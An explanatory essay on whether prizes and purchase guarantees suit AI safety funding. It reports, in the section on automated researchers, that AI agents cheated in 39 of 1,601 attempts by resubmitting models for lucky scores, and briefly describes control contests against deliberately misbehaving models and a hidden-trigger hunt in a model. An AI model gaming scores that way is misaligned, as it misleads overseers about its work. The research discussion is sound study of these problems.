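# Prizes and purchase guarantees as ways to fund AI safety research

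## Paying for research and paying for results

Prizes and purchase guarantees pay for research by its results. The funder names the result it wants, promises a sum of money or a quantity of orders, and pays only if somebody delivers. Most research money instead goes to people who seem likely to do good work, before anyone knows what they will find. In 2026 the choice between these methods became a practical matter for AI safety, because people with large holdings in AI companies were preparing to give away more money than existing grant programmes could easily handle.

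AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. A large part of it is alignment research, which the British government's AI Security Institute describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, without damaging side effects, while people stay able to supervise and control them. Safety projects produce very different kinds of output. One may find that a popular training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes, and another may produce a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Some teams write software, such as a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions and halts suspicious ones. A few work on hardware, such as a device that would let an inspector confirm what a data centre's chips have been computing.

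### Push and pull

Push funding is money that a funder provides before the work is done, such as a grant that covers a researcher's salary for two years. Pull funding is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only if someone delivers a stated result. A software company uses pull funding when it offers $10,000 to anyone who finds a serious security flaw in its product. The difference matters most when a project fails. The funder loses the money it gave as a grant, but with a prize the loss falls on the team, which had to fund its wages and equipment from another source.

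An inducement prize is a sum that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal or does best by a stated measure. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks, and the team behind SpaceShipOne won it in 2004. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Physics, rewards existing work without having set a goal beforehand.

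A purchase guarantee is a funder's promise to buy a product in quantity. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a purchase guarantee that binds the sponsor to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a future product that meets a specification. Donors set one up for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

Often only one customer wants the product that a purchase guarantee covers. A market with a single or dominant buyer is called a monopsony, such as the market for tanks in a country where the national army buys them. Hold-up is the buyer's power to force the price down once the supplier has spent money it cannot recover. Suppose a parts maker builds a factory to fit one carmaker's engine, and the carmaker then offers half the price it had discussed. The parts maker has nowhere else to sell. A supplier that expects this may never build the factory, so a purchase guarantee has to prevent the buyer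 from lowering the price later.

### Why companies do too little safety research

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe. The usual argument in economics for others to pay as well is that part of the benefit of research goes to people who did not share the cost. Suppose a monitoring method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $20 million in accidents. Together they would gain $100 million, before counting any benefit to the public, so the work is worth doing. But no company will do it alone, since it would spend $50 million to gain $20 million. In general, a company pays for research only if its own benefit *b* exceeds the cost *C*, whereas society gains whenever *Nb* + *P* exceeds *C*, where *N* is the number of companies and *P* is the public benefit.

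The five could split the bill, but each does better if the other four pay. Waiting is even more attractive because the $50 million is a fixed cost (the same whether the method protects one product or a thousand) and must be spent before anyone knows whether the method works. A rival that waits can read the published paper and spend its own $50 million on a better product.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research has all of these features. Its results are mostly intangible, and economists find that intangible assets such as algorithms produce more spillover than other assets. Much of the work is also exploratory and requires heavy spending before any return. Trout makes an exception for incremental work, since companies have put great effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's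 answers steer its training. He suspects that the underinvestment is in newer lines of work, such as mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a neural network do) and designs that could be formally proven safe.

Trout's evidence that this shortfall exists is weaker than the theory behind it. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples included everyday faults such as biased decisions, the total hardly changed but fewer people chose "much more", and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey is suggestive, but opinions don't measure the size of the gap. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, roughly estimates that spending on AI is 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety,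 but safety could still be getting enough at that ratio. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance, which could gather safety research into a single insurer and so keep the benefits with those who pay. He still calls public grants essential.

A theoretical paper from October 2026 complicates the picture. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

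*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect safety training, *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ reflects how useful the provider's general data is for the firm's particular task, and β how quickly extra data reduces accidents.

The result arises because *n* lowers every firm's costs, while *k* lowers only one firm's. The provider recovers only the part of the benefit that it can bargain for in fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for market welfare. Each firm, however, invests more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because lower costs let it take sales from its rivals.

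Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller failures such as toxic language or bad advice, so it cannot settle Trout's main worry. The two arguments are compatible, though. Competition already rewards a company for fixing faults that its own customers notice, so the case for outside money is strongest where the harm is rare and severe and every developer could use the result. A grant makes up for spillovers as well as a prize does, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds.

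### How funders pay today

So far funders have nearly always chosen grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide, donors gave around $9 million to the field in 2017. In 2025 a single philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient supplied the 2025 figure privately and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Prizes for AI safety exist on a much smaller scale.

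The largest recent public programme shows how the push method works. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The AI Security Institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, then shortlisted 101. Its staff worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. One grant went to physicists at Stanford, who receive the money whether or not the new training algorithm they are testing makes a model's behaviour easier to predict.

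A second round has not followed as planned. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that one would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute now says, in an undated notice on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.

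The AI companies' joint effort is smaller. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in October 2023. The fund has paid out two rounds of grants, and the remainder will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Individual companies also give help in kind. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

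Britain's Challenge Fund, described in the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, falls between paying for research and paying for results. It awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on agreed milestones. But the institute chooses the recipients in advance, and nobody else can claim the payment by reaching the milestones first, so the scheme is more like a grant than a prize.

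### The shortage of grantmakers

All these programmes need people to read proposals and judge applicants, and in 2026 that need became the main argument for pull funding. Advocates reason that grantmaking grows only as fast as its staff. With a prize or a purchase guarantee, the funder decides what it wants and what it will pay, and then anyone in the world can try to produce it without a grantmaker having to know who they are.

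The sums that prompted this are large and uncertain. The Next Web traces the best-known estimate to a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, or about $37 billion a year if the owners spend a tenth annually. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger compared spending on that scale to four or five Gates Foundations. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts the 10% rate as reasonable but warns that the total depends on the share prices of two volatile companies.

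Part of this wealth has since become easier to sell. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as KSL reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge is voluntary and revocable according to the company's listing documents, as World Journal reported in *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. These figures also cover every cause, from global health to animal welfare. A forum post, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates that $6.84 billion a year would reach AI safety. That estimate depends almost entirely on guesses about how fast the owners sell and which causes they choose, but it is still several times what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026.

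AI safety has perhaps 50 full-time grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that a new recruit to Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer recruit the money would usually go unspent for another year. His post is a job advertisement, which is a reason to discount these claims somewhat. Stronger evidence of the shortage is his report that Coefficient closed an open call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside the slower work of finding founders for new organisations.

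Several commenters on the post were not persuaded. One named five established groups that could absorb another $10 million, and pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives out millions of dollars using temporary assessors who work for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from funders other than Coefficient, some could use more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting in its queue. Only the groups in the queue are held up by a shortage of grantmakers. Another reader asked why 50 grantmakers should find it hard to cover an estimated 1,400 people in the field, or 28 each. A Coefficient employee replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many more people could enter the field with funding.

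Even if the shortage of grantmakers is real, the obvious solution is to hire more. At $30 million to $100 million per grantmaker, giving away $6.84 billion a year would take roughly 70 to 230 people. That is a lot for a field of 50, and Coefficient often fills fewer posts than it advertises, but it seems achievable over several years. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to take up the career, speaks of "dozens" of new grantmakers if annual giving only doubles. Funders could also speed up each decision. *What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes that specialists work out what the field needs and design the projects, leaving grantmakers to judge only whether a given person can carry out a given plan.

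So hiring looks sufficient if the money arrives gradually and the recruits are competent. The case for pull funding is stronger if several billion dollars arrive within a year or two, or if the best people are outside the field. The Alignment Project is a partial counterexample on the second point, since its ordinary open call drew applicants from 42 countries, though it then had to assess over 800 proposals. A prize would have removed that task, but someone would have had to define success in advance and then check the submissions against that definition.

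## Deciding whether a safety problem suits a prize or a purchase guarantee

A prize spares the funder from choosing among applicants, but this works only for some problems. In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney would expect a prize to work when nobody can predict the winner, potential solvers know more about their own chances than the funder does, a solution is easier to check than to find, and publicity helps or at least does no harm. Most of these conditions apply to purchase guarantees too, but the funder must also want the result in quantity.

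### What the funder has to know

The economics behind these conditions goes back to Wright (1983), who compared patents, prizes and research contracts in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*. A patent is an exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed period, and a research contract pays a chosen team to do agreed work. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal account of how the choice should depend on who knows what. They start from an imaginary case in which the funder and every research team know each project's cost and value. The funder could then pick the best projects and pay for each on delivery. Other arrangements become attractive only when someone lacks this information.

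A prize can give an inventor the same incentive as a patent without pricing out users. Suppose an invention would be worth *v* a year to its users if anyone could sell it at cost. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) assumes that a patent holder captures a fraction π of that value for a discounted period *T*, earning π*vT*. The holder's high price also drives away people who would have paid the cost but not the markup, which wastes a further *dvT*, where *d* is the fraction of value lost. A prize of π*vT* provides the same incentive and avoids this waste if the sponsor lets everyone use the invention, but the sponsor can set the prize this way only if someone can establish *v*.

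Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, trace this argument to Wright but doubt that it explains why sponsors offer prizes. They point instead to practical advantages such as publicity and the freedom to reward unpatentable achievements. Their explanation fits AI safety better, because few safety results would earn much under a patent and the alternative to a prize is usually a grant.

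Maurer and Scotchmer make a more serious objection, which is that models like Wright's assume everyone knows how research spending turns into results. Ideas can be scarce, and a single person may think of an approach that no sponsor would have requested. A sponsor can announce a prize in advance only for a need it already recognises. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prizes where the sponsor can specify the need but does not know which technology will meet it, and where researchers need a guaranteed minimum return to take the risk. If the sponsor also knows which technology it needs, it can order it directly.

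A funder with only a vague need can ask for ideas before it writes a specification. The US Air Force did this with the F-22 fighter, as Maurer and Scotchmer recount. In 1981 it asked industry for ideas and received proposals that ranged from an ultralight aircraft to a 120,000-pound "battle cruiser". It based detailed requirements on the best of them and waited until 1986 to choose two companies to continue.

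### Applying the conditions

If one team is plainly the best, an open contest wastes the other teams' money, and Delaney would fund the obvious choice directly. But Gallini and Scotchmer show that with a single qualified team, a prize equal to the social value of the result works very well, because the team then gains exactly what society gains. With several teams of different ability, an open prize cannot ensure that the cheapest one does the work or that anyone works at the right speed. In their account, the best arrangement combines fixed fees with a reward set separately for each team. A funder who can predict the winner therefore has reason to avoid a contest, but can still offer that team a fee plus a bonus on delivery.

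The strongest economic reason to use a prize is that a team can know more than the funder about its chance of success. It may know that it has half of a proof, or that its last prototype failed badly, while the funder sees only a confident proposal. Suppose a prize pays $1 million and an attempt costs $200,000. A team that cares only about its expected profit will enter if it puts its chance of winning above 20%, and the funder does not have to estimate that chance. But a prize also keeps out people who have a good chance but no savings, and it attracts wealthy teams that overrate themselves. Delaney therefore suggests combining a prize with advance funding.

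Grants also depend on results over time. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that the US National Institutes of Health pays researchers whether or not they deliver, but a researcher who fails will struggle to get the next grant. For researchers with a track record, repeated grants therefore work much like a prize. Newcomers have no such record, so a prize adds most when the funder hopes to reach people it doesn't know.

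A prize can also fail to bring together knowledge that is split among several teams. In an example from Gallini and Scotchmer, one company could do a project cheaply but doubts its value, while another has good evidence of the value but high costs. Neither invests, although the project would be worthwhile. A grantmaker who spoke to both might combine what they know.

How hard results are to check matters because the sponsor of a prize has to assess every serious entry. A patent office, by contrast, can let the market judge an invention's value, and the parties pay for a full examination only when a dispute reaches court. If judging an entry takes as much expert time as reading a proposal, the prize does not ease the shortage of grantmakers. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish between results that the sponsor can observe and results that a court could verify. A sponsor who is the only judge can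 always find a reason not to pay, and researchers who expect this may never start. Even a test that a court could apply has to measure what the funder cares about, because entrants will aim to satisfy the test exactly as written.

Publicity can make a prize worth more than its cash value. Delaney adds that some researchers do not want to take money from employees of AI companies, and that a prize with clear criteria and independent judges would ease that worry. But a commenter on the forum version, *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), argued that enthusiasts underestimate how much organisers must do to find entrants, make it easier to take part and give quick feedback. A prize that takes this much work still needs staff, though perhaps not the experienced grantmakers who are in shortest supply.

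Publicity does damage in sensitive areas. For example, a contest to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would produce working attacks, and the organisers would have to keep the entries secret until the developers had fixed the weaknesses.

### Knowledge and goods that come in units

The choice between a prize and a purchase guarantee depends largely on what it costs to supply a second user. Gallini and Scotchmer describe an invention as a mixture of information and physical embodiments. The inventor pays for both, but a rival who learns the information pays only for the physical part. A training method that makes a model more honest is almost pure information. Once it exists, the funder has no further units to buy, so a single payment is enough.

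According to Maurer and Scotchmer, France gave the inventors of photography pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year in 1839 in return for revealing the process at a joint meeting of two academies, and anyone could then use it. Modern prizes often don't make the invention free for anyone to use. Of 21 prizes that Brennan and colleagues list, only four made the winner hand over the intellectual property, and another 14 required a licence. A funder that wants every AI company to adopt a safety method has to write publication into the rules. It also has to pay enough, because an inventor with a better commercial offer can ignore the prize. John Hyatt developed celluloid to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for a substitute for ivory, then saw wider uses for it and patented it instead.

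A purchase guarantee can suit a product that is needed in large numbers, such as a device that reports what a chip is computing, because each unit costs money to build. A prize for a working prototype may produce only one, while a guarantee to buy thousands can give a manufacturer a reason to build a factory. The same applies to services that someone must supply repeatedly, such as security audits. Software is an intermediate case. Anyone can copy a program that monitors AI agents, but keeping it effective against new models takes continuing work, which a funder could buy by the year.

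Some projects need both kinds of payment. In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey study a buyer who wants a new idea and then needs it carried out efficiently. In their model, the best policy can combine a cash prize with the contract to do the work. The policy favours the inventor in awarding the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and puts the inventor at a disadvantage if it is not. For example, a small laboratory that designs a good chip monitor may be a poor choice to manufacture it, so the buyer can reward the design with a cash prize and have someone else build it.

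### Which areas of AI safety qualify

Delaney applies his conditions to the main areas of AI safety and puts compute verification first. This means confirming what a data centre's chips are doing, for instance to check that a country is keeping to an agreement. He is confident that such tools would be useful and that a funder could specify them in detail. The funder could offer a prize for a prototype, or guarantee to buy devices that restrict a data centre to running existing models.

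His ranking is reasonable, but he makes the checking sound easier than it is. It is much harder to write a test showing that a government with a large budget could not defeat a device than to specify the device's price and speed. If a team of testers fails to break the device in three months, the funder learns only that those testers could not break it in that time. Demand is also uncertain, because the devices have little use unless governments or companies agree to install them.

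Delaney groups hardware security with cybersecurity and with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove a fact about a computation without revealing the rest of it. These suit prizes to different degrees. A computer can check a zero-knowledge proof quickly, although experts would still have to examine the proof system itself. A tamper-resistant casing has the same weakness as the verification device, since nobody can demonstrate that all attacks will fail. Checking that an attack has succeeded is far easier, so a funder might do better to offer prizes for breaking security hardware and to guarantee purchases only of designs that have survived for some time.

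Delaney considers AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, moderately suitable for this kind of funding. He imagines a contest in which entrants use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions. Entries would have to reach a minimum success rate within a limit on computing power, and judges could score them automatically. However, researchers would have deliberately trained the strong model to misbehave, and a supervisor that catches it may miss a model whose bad behaviour arose some other way.

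Answers are also hard to check in interpretability. Delaney's example is a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find a hidden trigger in a model. The organisers could check answers immediately because they had planted the trigger, but with an ordinary model nobody knows the answer in advance. Delaney worries instead that research fashions change quickly, and he cites the decline of sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into simpler features. A prize for that technique would have become outdated, but a prize for finding what is hidden in a model, by any method, should last longer. His concern therefore bears more on how a prize is worded than on whether interpretability suits one.

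Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification for a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. He considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of researchers agrees that alignment is solved, but rejects it as the main approach because progress will probably come in small steps. He is right about the whole problem but too pessimistic about parts of it. Alignment theory includes mathematical conjectures, and Delaney gives proofs as the standard example of work that is easy to check. The hard part is choosing a theorem whose proof would make real systems safer. A funder could employ a few theorists to choose one and then pay anyone who proves it. Narrow practical faults, such as a model's tendency to flatter users, already have public benchmarks.

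Delaney thinks policy research is a poor fit because judging it is so subjective. That rules out a prize with fixed criteria, but not a recognition prize. A commenter on the forum version proposed an annual award, modeled on the Nobel Prize, in which trusted judges would pick the year's best technical, policy and field-building work. Such an award might bring prestige to neglected work, but it would do little to guide someone deciding what to do next, and judging could easily take more time than it saves.

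### Problems that AI systems can already work on

Easy checking can weaken the case for a prize. If a funder can specify a problem and score solutions automatically, an AI system may be able to work on it directly, and the funder could pay for computing time instead. This option did not exist when economists first studied prizes.

The best evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models, including deception, agreement with users' false beliefs and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score from a separate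 program.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark *b*, the score was

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's result and the optimum is a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one benchmark. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

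The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had not been working towards, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

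The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Anthropic. Still, the agents cost far less per hour, at about $4 each in model use against $150 for a researcher. Five agents could run for the full 48 hours for $960, excluding the training chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

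In a follow-up test closer to commercial practice, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. All these results concern faults that researchers can already measure. Where a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

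These results weaken the case for prizes based on benchmark scores. Delaney's control contest is an obvious candidate for automation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their agents could search for better control methods in the same way. A funder should at least run such agents on its draft criteria before announcing anything. If the agents reach the target within a week, a $1 million prize would overpay whoever happened to run similar agents first. The trial would also expose weak criteria. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a lucky score.

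Supporters of prizes can answer that AI agents do research best when they can measure gradual progress with a score, while a prize can set a clear goal that has no such score and no known route. An example is a new kind of model with a mathematical proof that it will never take certain actions. This is a good answer for hardware, which somebody has to build and test physically. It is weaker for software and mathematics, because a capable team can often break a distant goal into steps that an agent can score. A prize may still work in that case, with entrants using AI agents, but the funder should expect the work to cost less and offer a smaller award.

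### Diverted effort and faster races

Delaney warns that a large prize may also draw researchers away from more important problems. Suppose 20 teams of five people spend a year on one prize. If they all come from a field of about 1,400, the prize has absorbed 7% of the field's labour for that year, and 19 of the teams may have nothing to show for it. The teams will also tend to hide useful findings from one another and repeat each other's intermediate work. Smaller awards for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them, would reduce both problems. AI safety loses little if most entrants would otherwise have been designing ordinary chips or trading software, so a funder should judge a prize partly by how many people from outside the field it is likely to reach.

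Another worry is that money for safety could speed up competition between AI companies. Two models are relevant, though neither includes a prize for safety research. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes developers who race for a large benefit and tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. A safe developer pays an extra cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s* but loses its gains with probability *p*. Developers as a group do better with safety when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour prevails only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* = 1.5, unsafe development therefore prevails when *p* is between 33% and 78%, even though developers as a group would do better with safety.

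Han and colleagues then let safe developers reward each other with extra speed. If the reward adds *g* to the recipient's speed and takes *h* from the giver's, the rewarding strategy has the advantage over the unsafe one when

*p* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*) / (3*s*)

With *g* = 3 and *h* = 1.5, the upper limit of 78% falls to 44%. Slowing down unsafe rivals usually works better than rewards, but it can suppress fast development where the risk is low enough for speed to benefit everyone. Rewards do not have that side effect, and Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody knows how large the risk is. Their model therefore does not support the fear that rewards backfire. However, it leaves out harm to the public, since a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it.

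The evidence for backfiring comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, who study subsidies for computing power. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety:

performance = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · performance^(−θ)

Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing for each purpose, *A* and *B* measure productivity, and α and β describe how fast more computing improves results. The exponent θ reflects how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. "Safety" means the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, which would hurt everyone.

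For identical developers, cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, for example, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84. A modest subsidy for one developer can also reduce safety, and often does even if that developer is somewhat more cautious than its rivals. A very large subsidy increases safety, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them in general.

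A cash prize to an AI company resembles such a subsidy if the company can spend the money on anything. The two differ because the company would first have to produce a safety result, and Jensen and colleagues leave payments tied to a promised level of safety for future work. Still, their model is a reason to be careful about who can win. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside the leading AI companies, arguing that cash motivates them more. This limit would also keep prize money from funding the race between those companies, and every developer could still use the result if the rules required winners to publish.

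## Defining success and judging entries

A prize sponsor has to write the rules before it knows what the entries will look like. It must decide whether to pay for meeting a fixed target or for the best entry, whether to use a score or judges, how much of the test to reveal, what winners must publish, and who hears complaints.

### Fixed targets and best entries

A sponsor can pay whoever reaches a fixed threshold, or whoever has the best entry at a deadline. With a threshold, the sponsor keeps its money if every entry falls short, and a team can estimate its chances without guessing how good its rivals are. But the sponsor has to know what level of performance would be both useful and achievable. A contest for the best entry avoids that problem and always produces a winner, though the winning entry may not be useful.

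A threshold usually also needs a limit on cost. In November 2026, XPRIZE, the nonprofit behind the Ansari X Prize, opened a $6 million competition called Accelerate Learning to improve reading and arithmetic among first graders in India. The main track, worth $5 million, requires mastery of these skills to rise by at least 25 percentage points for under $10 per child per year. A smaller track for new technology requires 50 points for under $40. Without the limits, a team could win by hiring a private tutor for every child, which no government could afford.

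Independent evaluators will measure the gains, and they need to compare them with gains at similar schools outside the programme. If mastery would have risen by 15 points over the year anyway, a programme that reports a 25-point rise has added only 10. A safety prize needs the same care, because a monitor for AI agents can catch every malicious action by flagging everything. The rules must therefore limit false alarms and running costs too.

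When nobody reaches the threshold, a sponsor can still award part of the money, as XPRIZE Wildfire did. The competition had an $11 million purse, and XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* reserved $3.5 million for first place in each of two tracks, one for detecting fires from space and one for putting them out with autonomous machines. In September 2026, XPRIZE (2026) announced awards of $4.55 million but no grand prize.

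In the autonomous track, a system had 10 minutes from ignition to find and extinguish a fire within 1,000 square kilometres of Alaska, while leaving decoy fires alone. The journalist Omar Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the defence company Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires. Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) reports that the company's sensors detected and verified the target in "12 minutes or less", when the limit for the whole task was 10. XPRIZE credits AURA Foresight only with meeting the time limit for detection. The judges gave the three teams $2.5 million for the parts they did well, and Anduril won a separate $1 million bonus for accurate detection.

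Five teams in the space track shared the remaining $1.05 million. The track's original goal, according to Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023), was to observe every fire across an area larger than whole states or countries within one minute and send the data to two ground stations within 10 minutes. XPRIZE's announcement gives no detection times, but it mentions technical gaps that still prevent reliable real-time detection from space, so this track presumably fell short as well. The $4.55 million excludes earlier payments, such as the $750,000 for autonomous teams reported in PG&E's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026).

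The partial awards made sense because the target was hard, and the sponsors learned which parts of the task remain unsolved. The trial could show much less about reliability, since each team was entitled to three test fires in eight hours. If one success in three were enough to win, a system that extinguishes only half of all fires would pass 87.5% of the time.

Entries for safety prizes are especially hard to judge because the failures that matter may be rare. If a system fails with probability *q* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1%, organisers need about 300 trials without a failure. Running that many trials is cheap for software but expensive when each one requires burning a physical product.

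### Scores and judges

A measured score leaves less to argue about, but it covers only what the sponsor thought to measure. Judges can reject a useless entry that scores well, if entrants trust them. XPRIZE used both methods in Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million competition to make substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet, and this led to a bitter dispute.

XPRIZE's *FAQ* promised $7 million for the "most innovative and practical solution that meets or exceeds the requirements", and another $3 million for second and third place at the judges' discretion. After the finals, XPRIZE's *Update on FTNB* (2024) announced that the teams had come close but none had won. The teams had already received $3 million at earlier stages.

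Some entrants had left long before, over a rule change unrelated to judging. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Multiple semi finalists regretfully withdraw from XPRIZE competition* (2023), XPRIZE told the semi-finalists in the summer of 2022 that Aspire, the main sponsor, would have a 90-day right of first offer on any investment in their companies. XPRIZE revised the clause in September, but companies still objected that it would delay their fundraising and licensing deals. By January 2023 only 20 of the 31 semi-finalists remained. The change probably weakened the field, since several of the best-known companies left. The Spoon's *XPRIZE announces finalists for 15m competition to develop more sustainable protein* notes that no finalist came from the United States, where investors have put the most venture capital into alternative proteins.

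In 2024, four of the six finalists disputed the decision to declare no winner. In AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists*, they say that every team had passed all the pass/fail tests, so under the rules the three highest scorers should have won. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, replied that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant answered that the public guidelines did not mention a minimum. XPRIZE relied on a clause that gave the judges "sole and absolute discretion" to declare no winner.

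The published terms partly support XPRIZE, because they required the winner to meet a standard as well as beat the other teams. But the finalists had a fair complaint if nobody had told them what score they needed. XPRIZE described the public guidelines as "high-level requirements" with "example testing criteria", which gave companies little information for deciding whether to spend years on an entry. One industry source suspected that Aspire had found none of the products worth investing in, but admitted this was speculation.

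A finalist told AgFunderNews that the contest had also led teams to build products for the competition instead of for sale, for example by matching the protein content of meat at the expense of taste. The finalist said the teams had spent far more than XPRIZE gave them and would not have entered if they had known how it would end.

A sponsor that uses judges should publish the minimum score and the weight of each criterion before anyone enters. It can also have the judges score a few existing products first, to check whether their scores agree and whether the minimum is attainable. The judges may still need the power to refuse an award, but the rules can limit that power to stated grounds, such as fraud or danger to users.

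### Hidden tests and published methods

Entrants have to know what a test measures, but if they can see the answers they may simply learn them. The Netflix Prize dealt with this well. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for predicting its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system did. Each entrant received about 100 million past ratings and had to predict 2.8 million others that Netflix kept secret. Netflix scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error:

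error = √(Σ(predicted − actual)² / *n*)

Its own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the deciding data, so the target was 0.8572.

A public leaderboard showed each team's error on half of the secret ratings, and the other half decided the winner. Entrants did not know which ratings belonged to which half. The split matters because a team that submits hundreds of entries can adjust its method to chance features of the leaderboard data, which improves its public score but not its score on the other half.

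In the Netflix Prize, a team passed the target of a 10% improvement in June 2009, which gave the others 30 days to beat it. Two alliances finished with the same error, 0.8567, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won. Netflix also paid interim prizes of $50,000 on condition that the winners published their methods, so rival teams could build on them.

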